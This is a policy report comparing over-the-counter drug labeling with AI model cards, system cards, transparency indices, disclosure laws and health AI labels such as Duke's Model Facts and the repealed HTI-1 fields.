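FDA now requires manufacturers to highlight or print in bold the name acetaminophen and the name of the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. According to Harben and colleagues, regulators introduced this requirement without published research showing that it worked on over-the-counter labels. Their 2021 results suggest that it does work. However, research on study texts indicates that highlighting loses its advantage when there is too much of it, and a product like Advil has many warnings that someone might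 want to highlight.

Careful testing can improve a warning. In one comprehension study, people gave more accurate answers about how they would act after reading a clearer warning about liver damage from acetaminophen, with more prominent advice on what to do after an overdose. In a test of several warnings about alcohol, people best remembered the one that described the danger explicitly and used red print. An icon marking acetaminophen reduced double dosing in hypothetical situations and seemed to help people with limited literacy most. These results all come from simulated settings, and Catlin and Brass note that nobody has yet systematically studied how an added icon or warning affects attention to the rest of the label.

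Labels grow anyway because a regulator that leaves a newly discovered danger off the label is open to obvious criticism, while each added warning makes the label only slightly harder for everyone to read. A regulator could resist this by retesting the whole label whenever it adds a warning, to check whether people still understand the old ones.

### When the buyer has to do more than read

The FDA's speaker at the 2026 meeting said that the Drug Facts panel is small and that consumers often miss important points however carefully a company writes it, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy. Most drugs that are easy to sell without a prescription have already switched to over-the-counter sale, and those that remain tend to have more complicated risks.

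The agency addressed this in its 2024 rule by creating the "additional condition for nonprescription use", a step that a buyer must complete before buying or using the drug. For example, the buyer might have to answer health questions in an app or by automated telephone, and be able to buy the drug only if the answers show that it is suitable for them. Or they might have to watch a video about using the drug and then answer questions to show that they understood it. Anyone who fails can still ask a doctor for the drug, because the rule lets a company sell it by prescription at the same time.

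*Labeling requirements for a nonprescription drug product with an additional condition*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows this only if the company demonstrates, and FDA agrees, that "labeling alone is insufficient". The Drug Facts label is still required. The front of the package must also carry a yellow banner containing only a notice about the condition, in bold black type. The type must normally be at least 12 points, twice the minimum for the body of the Drug Facts label. If a company sells the drug without carrying out the condition as FDA approved it, the company is guilty of misbranding.

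According to Hayes (2025) in *Convergence*, FDA officials advised companies to start with a complete Drug Facts label, improve it, and test it on consumers. Companies should propose an additional condition for nonprescription use only if people still choose or use the drug wrongly. One official said that a common problem in these projects was companies "cherry-picking the warnings and precautions you like and ignoring the rest." These companies leave out warnings even though they know FDA will check their work.

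As of July 2026, FDA had not approved any drug with an additional condition under the rule. It had also approved few ordinary switches. FDA's *Prescription to Nonprescription Switch List* shows none in 2024 or 2025. The two approved in 2026, an acne gel and the naloxone spray Rextovy, rely on labeling alone.

A consultant told Hayes that AstraZeneca was likely to be the first to apply, with rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug in the same family as lovastatin. The company has tested a web app that decides whether a person qualifies. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) describes the trial, in which 1,196 people with a median age of 63 used the app. Its initial decision agreed with a clinician's assessment for 90.7% of them. Over the six months of the trial, the final outcome matched the clinician's assessment for 98.1%, and average LDL cholesterol fell by about a third.

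This is much more encouraging than anything Merck achieved with lovastatin, which may be because a questionnaire breaks one difficult judgment into a series of simple questions. People only have to deal with one statement at a time, which they do fairly well in label comprehension studies. Software can then combine the answers without leaving out a criterion.

However, only 4.1% of the trial's participants had limited literacy, compared with a third of the people in FDA's naloxone study. The trial also had only one group, according to AstraZeneca's registry entry, *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, and everyone in it used the application. Without a second group choosing from the printed label alone, the trial can't show how much of the success was due to the application. The lovastatin results are a poor substitute for that second group because they came from different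 people and a different drug, about fifteen years earlier.

A questionnaire also depends on honest and accurate answers. Someone who guesses their cholesterol level will get a decision based on the guess, and someone who wants the drug may try again with answers that qualify them. People in a trial have less reason to change their answers than customers who have already decided to buy the drug.

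## What do AI developers disclose now, and in what form?

AI developers publish a great deal about their models, but mostly for specialists and under headings that each company chooses. The European Union has a fixed form for general-purpose models, and researchers have proposed others, but these forms are intended for regulators, auditors and companies that build products on the models. Most disclosures meant for consumers are notices that they are talking to a machine.

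### From model cards to 200-page system cards

The 2019 model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed at a conference that January, had nine sections. The one closest to a medicine label was "intended use", where the developer was supposed to name the model's main uses, main users and "out-of-scope" uses, which are things people might try with the model but shouldn't. Mitchell and colleagues based this last entry partly on warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples was a warning against using a model on very short texts.

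A warning like that works for a model with one job. Developers of general-purpose models have much more to describe, and their documents have grown accordingly. Anthropic's card for the Claude 3 models had about 40 pages, and an addendum in June 2024 covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in fewer than ten. The system card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, had about 120 pages. The one for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had more than 200, about five times the length of the Claude 3 card from two years earlier.

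Companies also differ in what they add to their documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation for five leading models of late 2025. It found the most extensive safety tests in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5, including attempts by several outside organizations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 gave the most detailed account of a whole system, with sections on hacking tests in simulated networks, research on the model's internal workings, and the model's possible welfare. Meta emphasized Llama 4's environmental footprint and how to compress the model, while xAI concentrated on which requests Grok 4.1 refuses.

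Some of this would interest ordinary users if they could find it. OpenAI's tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, matter to anyone who asks a chatbot for advice. But someone who has learned where to find such a result in one company's card has to search again in the next company's. The FDA requires every Drug Facts label to follow the same order, partly to spare shoppers that effort.

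### 947 section names

Mamirov and colleagues also measured how much the headings vary. They added 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to the documents for the five leading models, and found 947 different headings, about nine per model. They then used software to group headings that seemed to mean the same thing. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the license under eight.

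The headings are probably less inconsistent than the count suggests, since two can differ by one word and introduce the same content. It may be worse for readers when the same heading is used for different content. On Hugging Face, a "Usage" section may describe what a model is for or give a few lines of code for running it. A Drug Facts label separates the two under "Uses" and "Directions".

AI disclosures are inconsistent mainly because they are largely voluntary and nobody has the authority to set the format, according to Mamirov and colleagues. Documentation also takes staff time, and training details can help competitors. Within a company, the engineers, safety team and publicity staff may each write their own part with little coordination.

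Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every developer of a high-impact model would complete, including the intended use, the main tests with their exact names, the general types of training data and the known areas of risk. Developers could keep their existing cards and add the core to them. Mamirov and colleagues decided against a complete replacement for today's formats because they thought it would only add another to the many that exist. They also rejected a single global standard as too slow to negotiate, and written advice on producing better cards as too weak.

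They turned the idea into a scorecard worth 100 points. It has eight sections and, despite the proposed limit of 30, 36 fields.

| Section | Points | Examples of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Hallucinations (confident false statements), deception, resistance to users who try to get around safeguards |
| Critical risk | 20 | Help with weapons or hacking, child safety, privacy |
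| Model details | 15 | Developer, version, release date, architecture |
| Model data | 15 | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10 | Main uses, main users, out-of-scope uses |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Whether the model accepts text, images or sound |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, software, energy use |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | What the developer has done to reduce the risks |

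This would be a real improvement for anyone comparing models professionally, especially because Mamirov and colleagues want companies to publish the fields in machine-readable form. But it wouldn't be much like a Drug Facts label. Out-of-scope uses are worth only three points, whereas warnings fill more than half of the Advil label. None of the 36 fields covers when users should stop relying on the model, or which users should ask someone for help before using it.

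### Which sections stay empty

Hugging Face offers developers a template for model cards, but they don't always fill in every section. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 cards from the site. Developers completed the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, although those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads.

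The "limitations" section was among the least filled in, although its equivalent on a drug label is the part most useful to a buyer. Developers already know how they trained a model, but finding out where it fails takes extra work, so a sparse section doesn't necessarily mean they wanted to hide something.

In the smaller sample of 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues distinguished topics that developers covered in detail from those they only mentioned. More than 90% of cards included the model's architecture, its computing requirements and some measure of performance. About 65% included information on safety evaluation, and about 60% on bias or on out-of-scope uses, but much of this information was superficial. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model produces its answers.

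Evaluation information was often missing from the 32,111 cards in one study but present in over 90% of the 100 cards in the other. The samples probably explain much of the difference. Hugging Face contains many small experiments and variants of other people's models, while Mamirov and colleagues wanted cards from a range of model types and sizes. They also counted a topic as present even if the card barely mentioned it.

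Mamirov and colleagues had AI models score the public documentation of 50 models against their scorecard. For each field, the system searched the web, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Developers lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%). Each of these fields is worth four points per model. A field worth one point could lose at most 50 points across all the models, so the ranking of gaps partly reflects the weights that the researchers chose. The percentages don't depend on those weights, and they are high for problems that would matter to a parent.

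The exercise cost less than $3, so a regulator could easily use the same method to check thousands of cards for missing information. But a detailed, false account of a safety test would receive full marks, so the regulator couldn't use it to check whether the information is true.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers a broader range of company disclosures, with 100 yes-or-no indicators on the materials that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. (Foundation model is another name for a general-purpose model.) Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

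Companies disclosing less may not explain the whole drop from 58 to 40, because the test also changed. The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, model use and monitoring, and it included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted reports on themselves, often with information they had never published. In 2025, several declined, and the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves.

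Some of the decline is real, though. Scores fell for most of the companies that appeared in both years, by 2 points for Amazon, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but it did not in 2025, even though it was one of the three highest scorers.

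Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. This matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones.

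IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers. A likely reason is that a bank or hospital can demand documents before it signs a contract, while a person who downloads a chatbot can only accept the terms or go elsewhere. The largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

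xAI's result is a useful warning about transparency scores. It came joint last here, yet Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leaders, at about 80%. They gave nearly half their points to safety evaluation and critical risks, which xAI's documents emphasize. The index has many indicators on data, computing and effects on society, where companies disclose least. Anyone who designs a fixed form for AI will have to make the same choice about what counts, and a company can look open on one form and secretive on another.

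### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require some AI disclosures. Outside health care, which has its own rules, the most important laws for developers of general-purpose models are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 8094, would create a national requirement. The table compares these laws and the bill with the rules for over-the-counter drugs.

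| Rule | Main readers | Who checks the content | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Facts label | Consumers | FDA sets most of the content in advance, but reviews the individual label before sale only if the product needs its own approval | Seizure of the stock, a court order to stop sales, prosecution |
| EU AI Act | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | The European Commission's AI Office, when it requests documents or investigates | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
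| California SB 53 | Officials, researchers and the interested public | Nobody before publication; the state attorney general can sue afterwards | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| H.R. 8094 (bill) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the public | The FTC, with no approval before publication | The FTC's existing penalties |

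The EU comes closest to a fixed format. Its Model Documentation Form is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that helps developers show they are complying with the AI Act. The form covers the model's basic properties, distribution, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Boxes beside each item show whether the information should go to the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. None of the boxes is for consumers, but the code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

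The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Commission has issued a template for it. The summary is therefore a fixed public form, but it is mainly useful to people such as authors who want to know whether a company has used their work. A parent could read a complete summary without learning whether the chatbot is suitable for a child.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, including for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine depends on turnover, so large companies have much more to lose from it than from the American penalties. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

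SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage these risks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, giving its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They can use a system card for this, in any format.

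The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and large developers from misrepresenting whether they are following their own frameworks. These bans would not cover a false claim that a chatbot gives reliable advice about medicines, though ordinary consumer-protection law might. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

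### The federal bills of 2026

H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, is aimed more at ordinary users. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it in March 2026 with one Republican and one other Democrat. He said in a press release that the bill would help people decide whether to trust a model for a particular purpose, as FedScoop reported in *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*.

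The bill would direct the FTC to write disclosure rules for developers whose models are particularly powerful or have more than 10 million monthly users. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Developers would have to describe the model's intended purposes, its foreseen limitations and risks, and how they monitor harmful incidents. They would also have to report test results, including how the model responds to questions on 12 subjects where the risk of a harmful or inaccurate answer is higher, among them health, elections, loans, hiring, and information about children and older people.

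That list could be the basis of a good consumer label. Before asking a chatbot about a medicine, someone could look under health to see how well the model performs and what precautions are in place. The bill would also require companies to present the information on their websites in a "human-readable and consumer-friendly format", and it would require a central FTC site where the public could find information on every model.

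But the FTC would also have to let developers comply by publishing the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". Depending on how the FTC wrote the rules, the limitations that matter to a consumer could end up on page 140 of a 200-page PDF. FDA doesn't let a drug company replace the Drug Facts panel with the prescribing information, even though the prescribing information contains more facts.

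Under the bill, developers would submit information to the FTC but would not need its approval before publishing it. The FTC would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties; the existing ones are a little over $50,000 for each knowing violation. Companies could redact information to protect security if they briefly explained why.

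In September 2026, the four senators who had compared system cards to nutrition labels introduced their own bill, which Targeted News Service calls the AI Systems Transparency Act. It too would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, more directly addresses who checks developers' disclosures. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, want the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. An auditor could discover that a company had not done what it described, which a reader of the published document usually can't. FDA's role would still differ from the auditors' because FDA helps decide what the label says as well as whether the company has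 told the truth.

All these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

A drug company that misbrands a product can lose the stock, and a first criminal conviction can bring up to a year in prison, or three years if the company's staff meant to defraud or mislead. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a false statement may have to pay a fine but can keep offering the model.

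Drug law also requires mandatory information to be not just true but written in terms that ordinary people are likely to understand, which the AI laws mostly do not. SB 53 and the EU form have no comparable test for consumers, so a developer can comply fully with a document that most users of its chatbot couldn't follow.

### Notices for people who use chatbots

Some laws require disclosures to consumers, mostly inside the chatbot itself. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This is about the closest current AI law comes to the "Do not use" heading on a Drug Facts label. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also provide a reminder at least every three hours of continuous use that the user should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

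Several federal bills would extend this kind of notice. Senator Mark Warner and two colleagues introduced the simplest in June 2026. It would require clear labels on AI-generated content and on chatbots, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). Such labels are useful against deception, but they disclose only the presence of AI, like a medicine box that discloses only that it contains a drug.

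The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice, goes much further. Despite its name, its main protections would apply to users of all ages. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human at the start of each conversation and at regular intervals. It would also have to recognize when a person wants advice about their own "high-stakes decision", such as whether to stop taking a medicine, sign over power of attorney or move retirement savings. The user would then receive three messages:

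- The chatbot is not a licensed professional and does not provide professional services.
- The user should not rely on its information alone, and should check with a professional, a caregiver or another trusted person before acting.
- The conversation does not have the legal confidentiality of one with a doctor or lawyer.

If someone appeared suicidal or described a medical emergency, the chatbot would have to refer them to human help and could not advise them on managing the emergency alone.

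These notices resemble the "Ask a doctor" warnings on a medicine, but they would appear when a person was about to make the decision. That is an advantage over printed warnings, since many people throw away the carton. However, unlike a printed warning, which anyone who looks can see, a notice would appear only if the chatbot detected the situation, so a user who asked about a drug without mentioning that they were taking it might never see one.

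The bill would leave most of the wording to the companies. They would have to make the notices easy to understand, with the needs of older adults in mind, and take "reasonable steps" to ensure that users understand what chatbots are and their limitations. They would not have to test the notices on anyone, so a company could meet the standard with wording that its own lawyers found clear. FDA, by contrast, expects label comprehension studies for a new over-the-counter drug.

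Each knowing or reckless violation could cost a company up to $50,000. The company would normally have 60 days to correct a first violation without a penalty, unless it had intentionally deceived people or created a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies would also report serious incidents to the FTC and the National Institutes of Health every year, grouped by users' age when the companies already knew it. The agencies would publish the totals, which could eventually provide evidence for better warnings.

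The three messages would be much the same for every chatbot, however good or bad it was at the task. Someone choosing between two chatbots for questions about medicines could not learn from these messages which one makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Developers sometimes publish relevant results, but in the system card.

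## What happened when medicine put labels on AI?

American hospitals have tried a drug-style label for AI. A team at Duke University published one in 2020, and in January 2025 a federal rule began to require similar information about predictive tools in most hospitals' record systems. The government has since repealed that requirement, effective December 28, 2026. One reason was that it saw no evidence that doctors and nurses looked at the information, though nobody appears to have published a count of how many did.

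### One page for Sepsis Watch

The Duke label came out of a planning discussion about a different model. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes that model, which estimated a patient's risk of dying in hospital at the time they were admitted. Its developers wanted doctors to use it to start earlier conversations about palliative care and how much treatment to give. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

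The seemingly harmless question reminded the team of a model that Microsoft researchers had described in 2015. That model predicted deaths from pneumonia to help hospitals decide which patients to admit, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where they got more treatment. A hospital that relied on the score might have given them less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

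A model can therefore be accurate for one decision and dangerous for another. Sendak and colleagues designed a one-page label called "Model Facts" so that clinicians would know when to use a model's output and when not to. They patterned its structure on product information for food, drugs and devices. The first label, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, was for Sepsis Watch, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

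| Section of Model Facts | What goes in it | Nearest Drug Facts heading |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is, where it is in use, and which edition | The title, loosely |
| Summary | What the model does | Purpose |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates a risk score | None |
| Validation and performance | How well it did in tests, and on which patients | None |
| Uses and directions | The task and the patients it is for, and how to use it | Uses; Directions |
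| Warnings | When not to use it | Warnings |
| Other information | Links to publications with more detail | Other information |

The sepsis label has four main warnings. Staff should use the model only in settings where someone has evaluated it. They should not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and they should not let it assign treatment automatically. Like the warnings on a box of Advil, these are organized around what the reader should do. Sendak and colleagues note that publications about medical models rarely discuss warnings or directions.

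An over-the-counter drug label has no section like the Duke label's "Validation and performance", because FDA has already decided whether the evidence supports the uses on the box. The Duke label gives the evidence to clinicians, who have to judge it during a shift.

The label is also specific to each hospital. Sendak and colleagues want any hospital that adopts the model to produce a new label with results from its own patients, much as hospitals keep their own records of which antibiotics still work on local bacteria. They also want a hospital committee to approve the model and its label, as committees already do for medicines, and every user to be able to see what has changed between versions. A drug company can print one Drug Facts label for the whole country, but a hospital with 20 predictive models would need 20 labels of its own and people to keep them up to date.

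### Why a high accuracy score doesn't help at the bedside

Developers of medical models often report accuracy as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts sepsis, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

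Sendak and colleagues argue that the AUC "provides no actionable guidance" for a clinician who has just received an alert. It measures only how well the model ranks patients, and a clinician needs to know at least two other things.

The first is how many alerts are false. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 develop sepsis. The model catches 16 of the 20, and also raises an alert for 98 of the other 980. Its AUC could easily be above 0.9, yet only 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14%, are right. A nurse who knows that figure will check the patient without assuming the worst, but might take the alert much more seriously if given only the AUC, or start ignoring alerts after the first ten turn out to be wrong.

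The second is whether the risk scores match patients' actual risks. If a programmer halved every score, so that a patient with a 40% risk appeared to have a 20% risk, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but a doctor who relied on the scores would underestimate every patient's risk.

The example label includes the AUC anyway, and also the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. The second is far more useful to a nurse, although it depends on how common sepsis is among the patients.

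### A design that nobody had tested

Sendak and colleagues described their layout as a starting point that needed rigorous testing before hospitals adopted it. They also noted that researchers who study risk communication advise against relying on words alone.

They found research on the "drug facts box" instructive, for example. The box, which is not FDA's Drug Facts label, is a short table of a prescription drug's benefits and harms, and researchers had evaluated it in several randomized trials. The Duke label had no comparable evidence behind it, not even a label comprehension study of the kind FDA expects for a new over-the-counter drug.

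It was also unclear where to put the label. A medicine label is on the box, but an AI prediction may reach a doctor as a text message that does not mention a model, so the doctor may not know to look for a label.

### HTI-1 and its 31 fields

The Duke label soon influenced federal policy. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has run a certification program for electronic health record software since 2010. The program is voluntary for developers, but its requirements affect most of American medicine. Nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026).

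ONC added such a condition in its HTI-1 rule, finalized in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The condition applied to "predictive decision support interventions", which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training or example data". Examples include sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon after leaving.

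From January 1, 2025, certified software that came with such a tool had to let users see 31 "source attributes", or fields of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a blog about AI in medicine, groups them roughly as follows:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it is for, and for which patients
- its known risks and limits
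- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of these tools, and it let hospitals read and modify the source attributes. But the company that supplied the tool still wrote the original entries, and no agency decided what could go under "intended use" the way FDA decides which uses can appear on a medicine box.

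The rule cited the Duke label several times. Duke then published a second version of Model Facts, with a few more fields to satisfy HTI-1, and allowed anyone to adapt it, including companies that sell AI tools.

Duke had written its first label for a clinician deciding what to do about an alert, but some of the HTI-1 fields are more useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the tool. For instance, who paid for the tool's development may matter a great deal to a purchasing team that suspects a conflict of interest, but it won't help a nurse respond to an alert. Putting everything in one document saves the developer work, but the nurse then has to find the four relevant warnings among 31 fields.

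### The Coalition for Health AI's card

Another version came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospital systems and technology companies. CHAI promotes its "applied model card" as a nutrition label for health AI. The card covers much of the same information as HTI-1, including intended use, performance, and known risks and biases.

According to the California Department of Justice, CHAI introduced the cards in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. That March, about 90% of the more than 150 members who answered a CHAI survey rated AI transparency as important. They especially wanted public disclosure of a model's limits and risks, and testing for bias in real use.

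Adoption by 36 health systems is better evidence of demand than the survey, because adopting a card takes some effort, while nearly anyone who joins a coalition for trustworthy health AI will agree that transparency is important. Neither figure shows how many people at those health systems read the cards, or whether a card has ever led anyone there to reject a tool.

### Labels for AI medical devices

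Some medical AI, such as software that looks for tumors in scans, is legally a medical device and needs FDA review. In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for these devices. It recommends that companies use the labeling to explain that the device uses AI, the model's inputs and outputs, how they developed and tested it, how well it performs, and its known limits. An appendix contains a sample model card.

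The guidance does not bind companies, and using the card is optional. But a company seeking FDA's permission to sell a device usually has to submit its proposed labeling with the application, so an FDA reviewer can compare the card's claims with the test results before any hospital sees the card. No other AI card in medicine comes as close to the arrangement behind the Drug Facts label.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, wants FDA to go further and set labeling standards for AI devices. She has proposed an "AI Facts" label, modeled on the Nutrition Facts panel, for people who want the details. She has also proposed a simpler mark, modeled on the symbols some countries put on the front of food packages, for people who will only glance at it.

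Two layers would ease the problem with HTI-1, where one document had to serve both the purchasing committee and the nurse. The experiments with medicine boxes also give the idea some support, since older adults noticed warnings several seconds sooner on the front of the package. However, someone has to decide what earns a simple mark. That is fairly easy for salt, which is measured in the same unit in every food. A sepsis alert and a tumor detector make different kinds of mistakes with different consequences, so a mark that ranked both on one scale would have to leave out most of what makes each one risky.

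### The case for repeal

ONC proposed to drop the HTI-1 fields in a rule called HTI-5, published on December 29, 2025, less than a year after they became compulsory. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, cited a presidential order on removing barriers to AI and gave several further reasons:

- Record-system developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information while treating patients.
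- There was no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a single field, or that the fields had led a hospital to test or remove a bad algorithm.
- The expected savings were not appearing. For sepsis alone, the office had predicted up to $3 billion over ten years, because better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive models.
- Technology companies outside the certification program could sell similar tools without any of these duties.
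- Developers found the requirements expensive and thought they held back innovation.

Busy clinicians may well not read about training data, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from an April 2025 letter by the EHR Association, which represents the developers who had to comply. The association wrote the letter only fifteen weeks after the requirement took effect, when many hospitals had probably done little with the new fields.

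The lack of public evidence doesn't prove much either, because someone would have had to collect usage records from hospitals or software companies and publish them to show how often people opened the fields. The office was also judging a ten-year forecast after one year, and hospitals take time to replace a sepsis model even after they learn that a better one exists.

However, the $3 billion was only a forecast. It depended on hospitals reading the fields, comparing products, switching to a better model, and then treating patients sooner as a result. The office had made the requirement national without first testing whether people would read the fields. FDA had at least tested the Drug Facts layout on shoppers before requiring it.

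The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. A hospital could buy two similar sepsis tools, one from its record-system company with 31 label fields and one from a start-up with none. But the fair solution might be to extend the requirement to the start-up, which ONC said it lacked the authority to do.

### The case for keeping the cards

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the repeal in a February 2026 letter from the state's Department of Justice. His office had been investigating bias in hospital algorithms since August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned had simply accepted their suppliers' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how the models worked, and some said that important details were proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this had reduced bias.

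This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but weaker evidence that they got it from the cards, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards were required. The letter includes no example of a hospital that read a card and then rejected or changed a tool.

Hospitals and insurers across the country used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card stating that the model predicted spending might have alerted a careful purchasing committee to the problem. It would have helped much less if it had described the output as "patient risk", or if nobody on the committee had known that spending differs by race.

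Bonta also argued that cards with poor information should be improved. He mentioned a settlement between Texas and a company accused of making false claims to hospitals about its medical AI. The example supports honest disclosure, but it also shows that when a seller fills in the form, someone has to check the answers.

His most practical argument concerns anti-discrimination law. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors. The repeal leaves that duty in place but removes the federal certification rule that made record-system companies provide much of the information. Software companies would save paperwork, but thousands of hospitals could each have to seek the same information themselves.

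### Who was supposed to read them?

Most public commenters opposed the proposal to remove the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams that oversee AI, buy software and investigate safety problems, rather than clinicians at the bedside. These teams could use a card before a purchase and return to it later to check whether the tool had performed as promised.

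If this is right, low readership among clinicians matters less than ONC thought. Hardly any patients read the long prescribing information for their medicines, but it is still useful because doctors and pharmacists do. HTI-1 should have been judged by whether purchasing and safety teams used the cards. There is no more published evidence about those teams than about nurses, and ONC's remark about the lack of evidence covered administrators too.

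Supporters also need to explain why so much of the policy's language was about users. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes the repealed requirement as a duty to display the information to clinicians at the point of care. Software companies built screens for people treating patients, but a committee could have managed with a document sent before the contract was signed.

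### The repeal and what remains

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the office had planned to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria but removed 14. Although ONC gave way on many points, the final rule still removes the model cards, with their 31 fields, and the duty to manage risks. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

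The health department expects the whole rule to produce savings worth $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year continuing forever. The model cards account for only part of that. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also predicts that lower costs will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. However, hospitals will be entitled to less information for comparing products. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in a statement that did not mention model cards.

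Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC's final reasons included the view that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. But many tools inside record systems are not subject to FDA's device review, so a hospital cannot count on an FDA reviewer having compared the developer's claims about them with the evidence.

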